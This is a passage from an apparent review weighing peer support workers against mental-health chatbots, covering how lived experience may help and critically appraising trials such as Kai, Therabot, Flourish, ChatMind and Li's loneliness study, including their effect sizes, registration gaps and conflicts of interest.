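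The example has to be someone who recovered, but that person need not be the supporter. The participants in *Leading by example* never met the therapist and only read a short paragraph. A clinician, a leaflet or a chatbot could pass on a true account of someone else's recovery, which might have some of the same effect. But a reader can't ask the person in a written story how they managed the bad weeks, or check whether that person was ever as ill as the reader is.

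### Relief from shame

Shame often comes from believing that one's trouble is rare or shows a flaw in one's character. That belief becomes harder to hold when someone the listener respects admits to the same trouble. Hackmann and colleagues quote an interviewee describing a woman with borderline personality disorder who no longer felt "like she's got two heads" because peer workers understood her. A 33-year-old man in Israel had been ashamed to walk around his neighbourhood. After taking part in an UPSIDES peer group, he accepted himself more, and later met his daughter again at a family party.

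At least two things could be reducing the shame. The first is information. The chatbot in the imaginary example told the woman that many carers feel guilty after moving a parent into a home, which is true whoever writes it. The second is acceptance by someone who knows the worst. A good nurse or an old friend can give that, and the addiction counsellors who had never been addicted thought that they did. A peer can give both at once, and their own experience is evidence that the information is true.

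Meeting others in the same position can also make shame worse. Cooper and colleagues report that some unhappy mothers in peer support groups felt more isolated after meeting other mothers who seemed happy.

### Practical knowledge

Peer workers have used the services themselves, so they may know which clinic answers the phone, what a benefits assessor will ask and how a drug's side effects interfere with work. Cooper and colleagues found that service users thought peers showed more empathy than other staff about the adverse effects of medication, and valued their help in navigating the system. Military veterans in one study valued their peer worker for connecting them to clinical help and social activities. In *Perspectives of key informants before and after implementing UPSIDES peer support*, informants described peer workers putting service users in touch with hospital staff.

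Gillard's research group proposed in 2015 that help from people with lived experience depends on trust. In their model, which *Peer-Led Models Focussed on Emotional Distress and Suicide Prevention* summarises, shared experience builds a trusting relationship, the peer becomes an example of recovery, and the relationship then helps the person connect with services and social networks. If that is right, a list of clinics would do little for someone who distrusts them all, even if it helps people who are ready to call one.

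Most practical information can be written down and sent in a message. Unwritten local knowledge is harder to replace. Going to an appointment with someone requires a person who is available, though that person may not need to have been ill.

Peer support may also help because the two people make a plan together. Joo, Van Vleet and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Mediating Role of Working Alliance in a Peer Support Intervention*, followed 45 older adults with symptoms of depression through eight weekly phone calls with a peer coach. The coach's view of how far the two agreed on goals accounted for 37% of the fall in symptoms. No other part of the relationship explained the improvement, including emotional closeness, which the researchers had expected to explain it.

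Agreeing on goals doesn't obviously require a shared illness, so this result fits poorly with the idea that peers help mainly through a special bond. The evidence is also weak, because the team tested six measures of the relationship and only one was significant (p = 0.04), which could easily happen by chance. The participants' own ratings of agreement showed the opposite pattern, though it was not quite significant. Because the analysis had no comparison group, some of the apparent effect may be people recovering with time.

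### Reciprocity between equals

Patients mostly receive help, but in peer support both people are supposed to give something, and the person who came for help can see themselves as having something to offer. Hackmann and colleagues found some form of reciprocity in 19 of the 20 papers they reviewed, and linked it to self-worth and hope. For a Tanzanian woman who used to isolate herself, the benefit was sitting with others who were unwell and encouraging one another.

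Reciprocity can fail when a peer worker shares too little or needs too much support in return. A woman in Hamburg told Goldfarb and colleagues that she had opened up completely, while her peer worker revealed little more than that she lived alone. Another felt that she had to "hold the space for the other person", so the meetings became a duty for her. A peer worker has to share enough to be an equal without needing to be looked after, and how much to share depends on the person they are supporting.

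Shared experience makes it easier for two people to help each other, since both know the subject, but it isn't strictly necessary. A neighbour can listen to someone's troubles one night and ask them for advice about a difficult son the next week. A written message can make the reader feel respected and even include a request for advice, but the reader's answer can help someone only if a person reads it.

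### Another person's time

Attention may matter partly because the listener could be doing something else. When someone gives up an hour to listen, the other person notices and concludes that they are worth the time. This would help explain why a short reply from a stranger on a forum can mean more than a longer, better one that took no effort.

Researchers have little direct evidence on this, but one of the UPSIDES interviews illustrates it. When a peer worker in Uganda could not visit a 26-year-old man, he phoned him instead and rang the man's mother to ask how he was. The visits later stopped because the programme had ended, but nobody had made this clear to the man, who wondered whether he had treated the peer worker badly or the peer worker was tired of him. He had taken the visits as a sign of what the peer worker thought of him, so he interpreted their end the same way.

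UPSIDES paid its peer workers, so they weren't giving their time freely as a friend would. People still valued the visits, perhaps because a paid worker can still choose to make an extra call, and perhaps also because people value attention whatever the motive. A study could test whether the motive matters by telling some people that their supporter is a volunteer and others that the same supporter is paid.

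This mechanism doesn't require shared experience, since a nurse who stays after her shift gives the same signal. But in several of the studies that Cooper and colleagues cover, peers were the staff who had time just to talk. Their advantage over clinicians may come partly from having that time, and a service could get the same advantage by giving its nurses fewer patients.

### When shared experience misleads

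Someone who has been depressed once knows one course of depression, one or two treatments and one town's services, and may assume that all of it is typical. Earlier research cited by Goldfarb and colleagues describes peer workers who pushed their own route to recovery on others. The UPSIDES interviewees did not report this, even when interviewers asked about harm, but all of them had completed the programme.

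Laboratory evidence suggests that similar experience can make people worse at judging each other's emotions. In *Different faces of empathy*, Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer (2020) ran four studies in which 803 people watched videos of others describing a painful event, such as signs that a partner was cheating. Viewers rated the speakers' emotions, and the researchers compared these ratings with the speakers' own. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, viewers who had been through something similar were less accurate, partly because the videos upset them more.

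The researchers could not control which experiences the viewers had had, so some other difference between the viewers may explain the result. The viewers also couldn't ask the speaker anything. Peer workers can ask questions, and the 15 who advised Hackmann and colleagues insisted that peers stay curious because nobody ever fully knows another person. They thought peers should share their own story only when the other person needs it, and never to establish credibility.

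More worryingly, Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015), in *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care*, found that people who had come through an ordeal judged others who failed at it more harshly than people with no experience of it did. In their first study, they asked people at a winter plunge into icy water about a man who had backed out of one. Those who had already taken the plunge were less sympathetic than those still waiting. In another study, described in Quartz's *The science of empathy*, 323 people judged a bullied teenager. Former victims of bullying were the most compassionate when the teenager coped and the least compassionate when he lashed out.

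Ruttan and colleagues suggest that this harshness arises because people forget how bad an ordeal felt but remember that they got through it, so it looks easier in hindsight. They also found that most people expect more sympathy from someone who has been through the same ordeal, and so might seek comfort from the wrong person. A failure such as a relapse into drinking could bring out this harshness. People still going through the ordeal did not show it. This creates a dilemma for services, because a fully recovered peer may offer more hope but less patience with someone who relapses.

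These were one-off judgements of strangers by people with no training in support, so they show a risk for peer work but not how often it occurs. Findings on addiction counsellors are mixed. Nielson cites one study in which recovering counsellors were more likely than others to diagnose alcoholism from the same facts. They may have seen their own history in the patient, or noticed something the others missed. Another study found that recovering counsellors used a wider range of techniques and goals, which doesn't fit the idea that they know only one way to recover.

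### What the work does for the helper, and to them

Reciprocity implies that the peer worker benefits too, and many say they do. In the reviews that Cooper and colleagues cover, peer workers described better wellness, more confidence, new friends and a route back into employment. Some were relieved they no longer had to hide their illness. UPSIDES informants in Uganda and Tanzania reported fewer relapses among the peer workers. These accounts probably overstate the benefits, since people who became ill because of the work may have left before anyone interviewed them.

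The difficulties of peer work are also well documented. Clients' stories can bring back a peer worker's own distress, especially when the client is more unwell than the worker ever was. Many peer workers don't know what their job is or when to mention their illness. Some called themselves "cheap labour", and some found that colleagues treated them as patients or left them out of social events. In *Experiences of peer support workers supporting individuals with substance use disorders*, Egyptian peer workers said that lived experience was not enough without training, and one feared relapse without a mentor. Those who had supervision relied on it heavily.

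More people now experience these drawbacks and benefits. NIHR, which funds health research in England, reports that the number of peer support workers in NHS England rose from 48 in 2016 to 862 in 2019.

Comparisons of peer workers with chatbots usually cover only the effects on the person receiving support. If a charity replaced ten peer workers with a chatbot and its clients did just as well, the workers would still have lost work that may have been keeping them well. But a service that relies on underpaid and unsupervised peers may be harming its staff while helping its clients.

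The table sorts the six mechanisms by what they seem to need. The entries are judgements, not measurements.

| Mechanism | Needs shared experience | Needs only a human | Could come from a well-written message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility ("you know because you lived it") | Yes, though its effect on recovery is uncertain | No | Only by passing on someone's real experience |
| Hope from someone who recovered | Yes, but the person who recovered need not be the supporter | No | Partly, through true recovery stories |
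| Relief from shame | Probably makes it stronger | Partly: acceptance by someone who knows the worst | Partly: learning that others feel the same |
| Practical knowledge of services | Only for unwritten knowledge and for people who distrust services | For going along to appointments | Yes, for most information |
| Reciprocity between equals | Helps, but not essential | Yes | No, unless a person reads the answer |
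| Another person's freely given time | No | Yes | Only if the reader believes that someone took the time to write it |

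## Trials of mental-health chatbots

A well-written message can provide some of what a peer offers, and chatbots can write such messages at any hour. Most trials of chatbots measure how much people benefit from using them, and a few compare that benefit with the benefit of help from a human.

The first trials tested scripted chatbots. In *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults*, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) randomly assigned 70 people aged 18 to 28 to two weeks of Woebot or an e-book. Woebot users did better on depression, with a standardized mean difference of 0.44, according to the review *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*. Participants knew which help they were getting, and Woebot Labs employed some of the researchers. The same review describes a later trial in which four weeks of Woebot was non-inferior to clinician-led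 group therapy. The trial team reported no effect size or significance test, so it is hard to tell how close the results were.

### Generative chatbots against a waiting list

Therabot, a chatbot developed by a team at Dartmouth College, writes its own replies. The team trained it on simulated sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy, and Psychiatric News (2025) reports that a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist were among the developers. A trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2025 assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to either four weeks of Therabot or a waiting list. Depression scores fell by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and by 2.6 in the waiting-list group. The Therabot group also did better on anxiety and disordered eating. Staff monitored the conversations and contacted participants when a message suggested danger or Therabot had replied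 badly.

The 2.6-point improvement in the waiting-list group matters when interpreting other studies. People often join a trial when they feel bad, and many feel better a month later whatever happens. A study without a comparison group attributes all of that improvement to the chatbot. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that depression had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations at ten weeks among 305 adults who used a chatbot called Ash. The study had no control group and included only people who filled in at least one later questionnaire, so anyone who gave up at once is missing. Even so, 48% of those included were non-responders. Palmer and colleagues at the company ieso Digital Health compared users of its anxiety programme with groups from outside the study, which is better than no comparison, but they did not assign people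 to the groups at random.

In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), Cachia, Zhao and colleagues assigned 486 undergraduates at three US campuses to six weeks with an app called Flourish or to a waiting-list control group. Flourish's chatbot talks with students about their mood and suggests things to do, such as paying someone a compliment. By the sixth week, its users reported more positive feelings (SMD 0.33) and slightly less loneliness than the control group, but the app had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety or stress. The team hadn't selected students for distress, so many had little distress to relieve.

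The gains are also fragile, because none of the eleven results in the main table would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing that many. About 74% of the app group and 70% of the control group answered the last survey. The paper gives average use as 3.5 days a week, but its fortnightly figures add up to about 16 days in six weeks, or fewer than three a week.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, searched for trials in university students up to August 2026. Chatbots reduced depression and anxiety more than waiting lists and other light alternatives did, with standardized mean differences of 0.41 (95% CI 0.27 to 0.56) for depression and 0.44 (0.27 to 0.60) for anxiety. The reviewers rated the certainty of these results as low, and they come from only three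 trials for depression and four for anxiety. A review of reviews, *Artificial intelligence in mental health care*, cites a larger effect on depression (0.61) but little or none on anxiety, stress and well-being.

An SMD of 0.4 is about twice the gain in personal recovery from peer support, but the trials differ too much to show that chatbots work better than peers. Many of the peer support trials enrolled people with severe mental illness who were already getting care, and some followed them for a year. The chatbot trials in this pool enrolled students, most of them with milder problems, and measured results after a few weeks or months. Nobody knows how a peer support worker would have done with those students, or how a chatbot would do with patients who have just left a psychiatric ward.

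### One chatbot against another

Comparing a therapy chatbot with a waiting list can't show whether the therapy itself matters. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, 2026) reports a three-week trial that tested this by assigning 147 adults to three groups. One used ChatMind, an app that steers people towards small, practical steps. Another was told to talk to ChatGPT as if it were a therapy chatbot, and the third was given nothing.

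Depression scores fell by 2.7 points more with ChatMind than with no intervention, and by 2.5 points more with ChatGPT. Both differences are below the 3.3 points that Kuta cites as the smallest difference that matters to patients. The difference between the chatbots was tiny (SMD 0.03), but its confidence interval runs from 0.46 in ChatMind's favour to 0.39 in ChatGPT's, so either could have a moderate advantage.

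Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group, and 92 of the 147 participants filled in the final questionnaire. Kuta suggests that ChatMind's fixed format and the extra step of entering a promotional code put people off. The chatbots ran on 2024 models, which are well behind current ones, so the result may not hold for today's versions.

Shao and colleagues found two older trials that compared MYLO, a scripted problem-solving chatbot, with ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns what people type back into questions. The estimates slightly favoured ELIZA, by 0.17 for depression and 0.19 for anxiety, but the intervals were wide enough to include large effects in either direction. Perhaps much of the benefit comes from putting a worry into words, in which case a crude program might be enough. Two small trials can't establish that, but they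 are a reason not to attribute all of a chatbot's benefit to its therapeutic content.

### Kai against group therapy

The largest and most quoted of these trials compared a chatbot with psychologists. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed students in Israel to 12 weeks of a chatbot called Kai, 12 weekly sessions of group therapy, or a waiting list. They reported the results in April 2026 in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*. Kai works inside WhatsApp or iMessage, remembers earlier conversations, and mixes open-ended talk with exercises and daily check-ins.

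After 12 weeks, anxiety on the GAD-7 had improved by 2.17 points more with Kai than with group therapy (95% CI 1.67 to 2.67), and by 2.15 points more than on the waiting list (1.65 to 2.65). By subtraction, group therapy was 0.02 points behind the waiting list, so three months with a psychologist had no measurable benefit for anxiety over waiting.

*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), a second paper on the same trial, reported the average scores in July. It counts 977 students, and the differences are slightly smaller, at 2.10 and 2.08.

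| Average GAD-7 score | Start | After 12 weeks | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | 6.18 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | 8.53 |
| Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | 8.78 |

Kai's users improved by 0.9 points on a 21-point scale, while both other groups got worse by 1.2 points. So 56% of Kai's advantage came from the other students getting worse.

The advantage may still be real, because the team assigned students at random and the waiting list shows roughly what would have happened to Kai's users without Kai. Reichman University's *Therapy at your fingertips* reports that the trial took place during "prolonged security tensions", so Kai may have protected students from a rise in anxiety and lowered it a little. But the average user felt less than one point better, which is less than someone would expect after reading that AI cut anxiety by two points. The two-point gap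 between the groups is also smaller than the 3.7 points that Kuta cites as the smallest meaningful difference in anxiety. Students rated themselves and knew which group they were in, which could account for some of the gap, as in the trials of peer support.

The difference in recovery rates looks much larger. Of the students who began with a GAD-7 score of 10 or more, 52 of 92 Kai users (57%) ended below 10, compared with 10 of 96 in group therapy (10%) and 8 of 110 on the waiting list (7%). These counts exaggerate small changes, since a student whose score falls from 10 to 9 counts as recovered. The waiting list's rate is also surprisingly low. People with high scores usually score closer to the average the next time, even without treatment, and 25 of the 46 waiting-list students with high trauma scores dropped below the trauma threshold. It isn't clear why so few students with high anxiety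 scores dropped below theirs, though the security situation may be part of the reason.

Kai also beat the waiting list on depression (by 1.99 points), well-being and life satisfaction. In the July paper, its advantage over group therapy on depression was only 0.65 points. This difference missed the stricter significance threshold the team used because it was testing several outcomes.

Trauma symptoms fell slightly in all three groups, with no difference between them. In HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, Shoshani said that trauma may need specialised treatment and closer clinical judgement, and that Kai was not designed for it. That is sensible, but the trial is weak evidence for it because the students had few trauma symptoms to improve. Their average score was 4.4 at the start, compared with about 4.0 among young adults in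 general.

In the July paper, Kai's advantage over the waiting list on anxiety was 2.9 points among lonely students and 1.1 points among the least lonely. The lonely students also wrote about twice as much to Kai each week. Shoshani and colleagues think this explains the greater benefit, but they ran that analysis after the fact. Students weren't assigned to write more or less, so they may have written more because they found Kai helpful.

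### Checking the records

Researchers register a trial before it starts so that they can't choose their outcomes after seeing the data. The July paper calls the Kai trial pre-registered and dates the start of data collection to 10 April 2025. But the trial's entry in the public register ISRCTN, *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), dates from 12 May and isn't marked as prospective. The entry lists substance use as one of six primary outcomes. The April paper's abstract names only the other five, and the July paper doesn't list substance use among its measures.

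The numbers of students don't match either. In the July paper, 1,032 people applied and the team excluded 55, which leaves 977 to randomise, but the April paper has 995. The missing 18 could be students who never answered the 12-week questionnaire, but the team should still have counted them among those randomised in the July paper. These discrepancies are unlikely to reverse a two-point difference in so large a trial, but they add to the case for a replication by an independent team.

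Dropout matters more for the later results. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reports that about 35% of each group was missing three months after the programme ended. The nearly equal losses are reassuring, but people may have left each group for different reasons. At three months, the difference in recovery from depression had also shrunk and was no longer statistically significant. Of the participants who had started above the threshold, 51% of Kai users were now below it, compared with 38% after group therapy and 37% on the waiting list.

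### Why group therapy did no better than waiting

Each therapy group had about 20 students and met for 90 minutes a week, so each student would get about four and a half minutes if they all spoke equally. Kai's users spent a similar amount of time on the app, an average of 82 minutes a week, but they could use it whenever they liked and its exercises adapted to each of them. Shoshani also suggested to HCPLive that a weekly group may not be enough for people under prolonged stress, and warned against presenting the result as AI being "better than therapy".

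Students attended 10.3 of the 12 sessions on average, so poor attendance doesn't explain the result. Average anxiety in the groups rose, yet 91% of students said the sessions were helpful. Satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether anxiety fell. The same caution applies to the 92% of Kai users who called it supportive and non-judgemental.

Comparing Kai with individual therapy would be a more demanding test. The register describes a second experiment, in which students would get Kai, weekly one-to-one sessions at the university's counselling service, or a place on a waiting list. Neither the April abstract nor the July paper covers it. Kai did better than a large group, but that group did no better than the waiting list, so the result is little evidence of whether Kai could match a counsellor.

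### Less wish for therapy

*Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Kai's users became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy. The research team had expected this, and the register lists it as a hypothesis, along with the idea that students who felt better would see less need for therapy.

Students may have wanted therapy less because they felt better, which could happen with any treatment that works. A more worrying explanation is that Kai gave them enough relief to put off getting help that would have done more for them. Looking at students who were still above the clinical threshold after 12 weeks could separate the two. If they also wanted therapy less, Kai would have been discouraging people who needed it. The measure covers only intentions, and the trial excluded anyone already in therapy, so it can't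 show whether students gave up care they already had.

### The people and companies behind the chatbots

Nearly all these chatbots had human staff supporting them. When Kai's software flagged a message as a sign of acute distress, licensed clinicians reviewed it and could contact the student. Reichman University also describes a human support team available day and night. Trained staff working under a clinical psychologist reviewed the conversations that Flourish flagged. Clinicians checked the 76 of Ash's 7,493 sessions that its software had flagged as possible crises. These trials therefore measured the effect of a chatbot with clinical oversight, and a charity that puts a chatbot on its website without it can't assume the same results.

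ChatMind's software sent people to national helplines if they used words that suggested a crisis, and for ChatGPT the trial relied on OpenAI's own protections. Nobody reported a safety incident, but 147 people over three weeks would be too few to reveal a rare one. The Kai and Ash studies also excluded people who were acutely suicidal or psychotic, and the chatbots' failures with such users have been reported elsewhere.

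Many of the researchers have a stake in the product they tested. Shoshani is chief psychologist at Kai.ai, and the university ran the trial with the company, although the study is registered as self-funded. Two of the researchers on the Flourish trial work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises the company and owns shares in it. Two of the four researchers on the Ash study work for its maker, Slingshot AI. The ChatMind trial recruited partly through another app from ChatMind's parent company. *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention* (Hang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review, also has a co-author who works for an AI company, Lingxin AI in Beijing.

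A financial interest doesn't make a result wrong, and some of these teams took precautions. The assistant who randomised the Kai students had no tie to the company, and the analysts didn't know which group was which. At Flourish, researchers without a stake led recruitment and data collection. But the choices that most affect a trial's result come earlier, such as whether to use a waiting list and how many people to put in a therapy group. Company researchers can make those choices in good faith and still choose a comparison that is likely to favour their product.

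### What each comparison can measure

A waiting-list trial gives an estimate of C that is useful for people who would otherwise get no help, though the wait itself can inflate the estimate. Comparing the chatbot with an e-book or another chatbot removes some of that inflation, because both groups get something immediately. Only a trial against a human doing a comparable job can begin to measure B minus C, the added value of a human.

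Lumen would suit a trial comparing an AI coach with a human one. *Design and Formative Evaluation of a Virtual Voice-Based Coach for Problem-solving Treatment* describes it as a voice coach on Amazon's Alexa that takes people through eight sessions of problem-solving treatment, each up to an hour long. Human coaches had delivered the same programme before. If researchers gave some people a human coach and others Lumen, the content would be nearly identical, so a difference in results would come mostly from whether a person or Lumen delivered it.

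The pilot trial, *Effects of a virtual voice-based coach delivering problem-solving treatment on emotional distress*, compared Lumen with a waiting list, so it can't show whether a human coach would have done better. Over 16 weeks, the 42 people with Lumen improved more than the 21 on the waiting list, with an effect size of about 0.5 for both depression and anxiety. With so few people, the confidence interval around an effect of that size runs from about 0 to 1.

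The human comparators in all these trials were therapists or counsellors, and none had the job of drawing on their own experience of the problem. The trials therefore give no estimate of A, the benefit from someone who has been through it, or of A minus C. Trials with lay helpers are closer to the carers' forum, but in *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, neither AI nor peer counsellors did better than no treatment in the main analysis.

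Members of Kai's therapy groups had some experience in common, because all were distressed students living through the same tense months. Several said that hearing from the others made them feel less isolated and made their own struggles seem normal, a relief from shame that people also describe in peer support. Their anxiety still rose as much as it did among students on the waiting list. The members had not yet recovered themselves and had only a few minutes each to talk, so this result doesn't show that lived experience fails to help. But it suggests that feeling less alone may not be enough to reduce symptoms.

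## Trials that compare AI with human peers directly

Psychologists provided the human help in the Kai trial. A few other trials compare a chatbot with ordinary people, who are more like the man on the carers' forum. Two of these, which both appeared in 2026, lasted weeks. The others lasted minutes, and the chatbot did better in some of them.

### Texting a student or a chatbot for two weeks

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) tested whether a chatbot can relieve loneliness in new university students, who often lose daily contact with friends and family almost overnight. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, they randomly assigned 296 first-term students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some texted another first-term student chosen at random, others texted a chatbot called Sam, and the rest wrote one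 sentence about their day. All answered the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a questionnaire about feelings such as being left out, before the study and on day 15.

The team tried to make Sam a strong competitor to a human peer. In *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, Li told Hepburn that they had consulted decades of research on relationships to learn what makes a friend supportive. They instructed Sam to validate feelings, make the most of good news and ask follow-up questions. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) treats it as unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Li said that it did, and that it could bring up a barbecue days after a student had mentioned it.

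Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student and by about 2% among those who texted Sam, a chatbot, or wrote a sentence a day, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students in both texting groups sent eight to ten messages a day, so the gap doesn't come from students ignoring the chatbot. Li had expected texting a person and texting Sam to work about equally well.

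Students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after writing their sentence. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that texting a person reduced negative mood by about as much. The added benefit of a human (B minus C) was therefore close to zero for mood on the day, but not for loneliness two weeks later. Li compared the chatbot to a painkiller, which relieves a symptom temporarily.

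The trial has some weaknesses. The human pairs met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting, which may have built trust that Sam had no chance to build. Few of the students were very lonely at the start. Li described the human pairs as significantly less lonely than the students who wrote sentences, and Sam's users as no better off than those students. These results don't establish a significant difference between the human pairs and Sam's users, which is the comparison that measures B minus C. Because two people who text each other affect each other's answers, 100 students in pairs provide less information than 100 students answering independently.

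The 9% fall is also hard to compare with other results, because a percentage fall depends on where the scale starts, and converting it to an SMD requires knowing how much the students' scores varied. The fall therefore doesn't show whether a texting partner does more or less for personal recovery than a peer support worker does.

### Why a less empathetic partner did better

Li's team had a GPT model rate the empathy in about 2,000 daily conversations, and Sam's messages scored substantially higher than the human partners'. A GPT model may overrate text from another GPT model, but the result fits other studies in which people rate AI messages highly. If Sam's messages were at least as caring as a student's, a lack of caring words doesn't explain why Sam didn't reduce loneliness.

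Li prefers an explanation based on reciprocity. Students wrote with much less empathy to Sam than to a fellow student, so they received support from Sam but gave little back. With a chatbot, Li told UBC, "you never have the chance to give something back". Interviews about peer support are consistent with this explanation, but the trial didn't vary how much support students gave, so students may have written more kindly because they were already getting on well with their partner.

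A fellow student also has a social life that the other person can join. Li mentioned research showing that acquaintances often introduce people to new groups, and Hepburn gave the example of an invitation to a game night. When the study ended, the team left the chat rooms open for another week. A third of the human pairs kept talking, compared with 14% of Sam's users and 3% of the students who had written sentences. About a third of those in human pairs exchanged contact details. A texting partner who becomes a friend reduces loneliness in a way that even the best replies could not, so chatbots may be least able to compete with people at reducing loneliness.

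Li also suggested to Hepburn that students want someone "in the same situation", and that lived experience is probably what AI lacks. If so, the benefit would come from shared experience and not just from talking to a human. The trial can't test this, because every human partner was a first-term student. A group that texted a friendly retired person would have helped to separate the two effects.

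If reciprocity explains the result of Li's trial, the result applies less well to peer support workers than to forums. In the trial, neither student was the helper, and both had the same instructions. A peer support worker has a caseload and a duty to keep the conversation on the other person. The trial could therefore be more useful to a charity choosing between a chatbot and a befriending scheme than to a hospital choosing between a chatbot and a paid peer.

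### Student counsellors posing as a machine

In *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, a team at Southern Medical University in Guangzhou randomly assigned 90 young adults with at least mild anxiety to three groups of 30. One group had two hour-long text sessions a week for four weeks with a chatbot that used cognitive behavioural therapy. Another had the same sessions with student counsellors, and the third got no treatment. The team told both treatment groups that their therapist was an AI, and the counsellors learned to write like one.

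The counsellors were undergraduates in psychology and psychiatry. The team trained 30 students for three months, chose the best ten and had an experienced therapist supervise them. The table shows the average GAD-7 scores, with final scores calculated by subtracting the falls from the starting scores.

| Average GAD-7 score | Start | After four weeks | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student counsellors | 9.17 | 5.60 | 3.57 |
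| AI | 7.97 | 6.04 | 1.93 |
| No treatment | 8.77 | 7.97 | 0.80 |

Neither treatment did significantly better than no treatment in the main analysis (p = 0.09 for the counsellors and 0.23 for the AI). When the team left out the three people who had dropped out, the counsellors did significantly better than no treatment (p = 0.009), but this result is fragile because it depends on excluding those three people.

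The counsellors' group improved more than the AI group, but it also started 1.2 points higher, which probably explains part of the difference. By the end the two groups were less than half a point apart. They differed much more in perceived benefit. On a scale from 15 to 75, the counsellors' group averaged 63.7 and the AI group 54.0, a gap of almost a full standard deviation. Kai's therapy groups showed a similar mismatch.

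The deception makes this small trial more informative than its size suggests. A person may do better with a human supporter for two different reasons. The human may write better replies, or the same replies may mean more to someone who knows that a human wrote them. Let B* stand for the benefit from a human whom people take for a machine. Then the worth of a human splits in two:

B − C = (B − B*) + (B* − C)

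Li's trial measures all of B minus C, because the students knew whether they were texting a person. Participants in the Guangzhou trial all believed they were talking to a machine, so it measures only B* minus C, the part that comes from what the supporter writes. The ten-point gap in perceived benefit therefore can't come from the comfort of knowing that a person was there.

In interviews, the counsellors' group made 18 comments about emotional support and the AI group made eight. The AI group complained 34 times that the chatbot's style was formulaic, which nobody said about the counsellors. The counsellors' group complained 53 times about slow replies. The delays might have revealed that their therapist was human, but nobody in that group voiced this suspicion before the team told them.

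There are four reasons not to rely on the result:

- **Selection after the fact.** The team describes the study as a post hoc analysis of anxious people from a larger project. That gave them room, even without meaning to, to choose participants who suited a result.
- **Inconsistent dates.** The paper dates the trial to August to October 2024. It also says that the team settled the criteria for choosing participants in April 2024, after the larger project had finished its initial data collection. And it describes enrolling and randomising these 90 people, 30 to a group, which is hard to reconcile with picking them out afterwards.
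- **An old model.** The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo in a version from October 2023, several generations behind current models. A formulaic style is the sort of fault that newer models have less of.
- **Muted counsellors.** The counsellors had to sound like software, and some participants found them mechanical. The team thinks this hid some of what a human can do, so the real gap may be larger.

The trial used an old model, which makes the human advantage look larger than it would be today, but its counsellors were muted, which makes the advantage look smaller. Nobody knows which effect is stronger. The trial is stronger evidence that the design works than that human replies are better.

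### Shorter trials, where the chatbot often wins

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) found that chatting with a human stranger for 15 minutes reduced loneliness no more than chatting with an AI companion. They paid crowdworkers to chat with a stranger, chat with an AI companion, watch YouTube videos or do nothing. Loneliness on a 100-point scale fell from 38.4 to 31.3 with the stranger and from 33.5 to 26.8 with the AI (effect sizes of 0.24 and 0.25). It rose among people who did nothing.

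The equal effects are weak evidence that the two are equally good. The chatbot group had 54 people and the human group 46, far too few to show that the chatbot was no worse. Each effect is also a before-and-after change within one group, which is little evidence about the difference between groups. The team excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited, mostly for failing a comprehension question, although the results held when the analysis included them. If nobody else joined the chat within a minute, the software moved the person out of the human group and gave them a chatbot posing as a human, so the people who talked to a stranger were not a fully random group.

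Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, ran larger experiments with newer models. They asked people to recall a recent emotional event and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. They then randomly assigned each person to one or the other, regardless of their choice, for a five-minute text conversation. Everyone knew which they had been assigned. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and the human listeners were other participants. The AI and the human listeners were given the same instruction to be supportive and empathetic. The analysis covers 944 people.

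About two-thirds chose the AI. Among them, those who got the AI rated the conversation higher than those who got a human, by roughly 0.5 standard deviations for empathy and 0.75 for satisfaction. Among people who chose a human, the AI was rated no better than a human on empathy, enjoyment or the wish to continue, and only slightly better on satisfaction. A language model rated the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not the person had chosen an AI, so the difference probably came from how people received the replies.

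People who wanted a human also rated their human listener as less supportive than they had expected, while people who talked to the AI found it more supportive than expected, whichever they had chosen. The human listeners were untrained strangers with five minutes, which is a low standard for human support. The result may therefore reflect how hard it is to comfort a stranger by text more than what a practised supporter would do.

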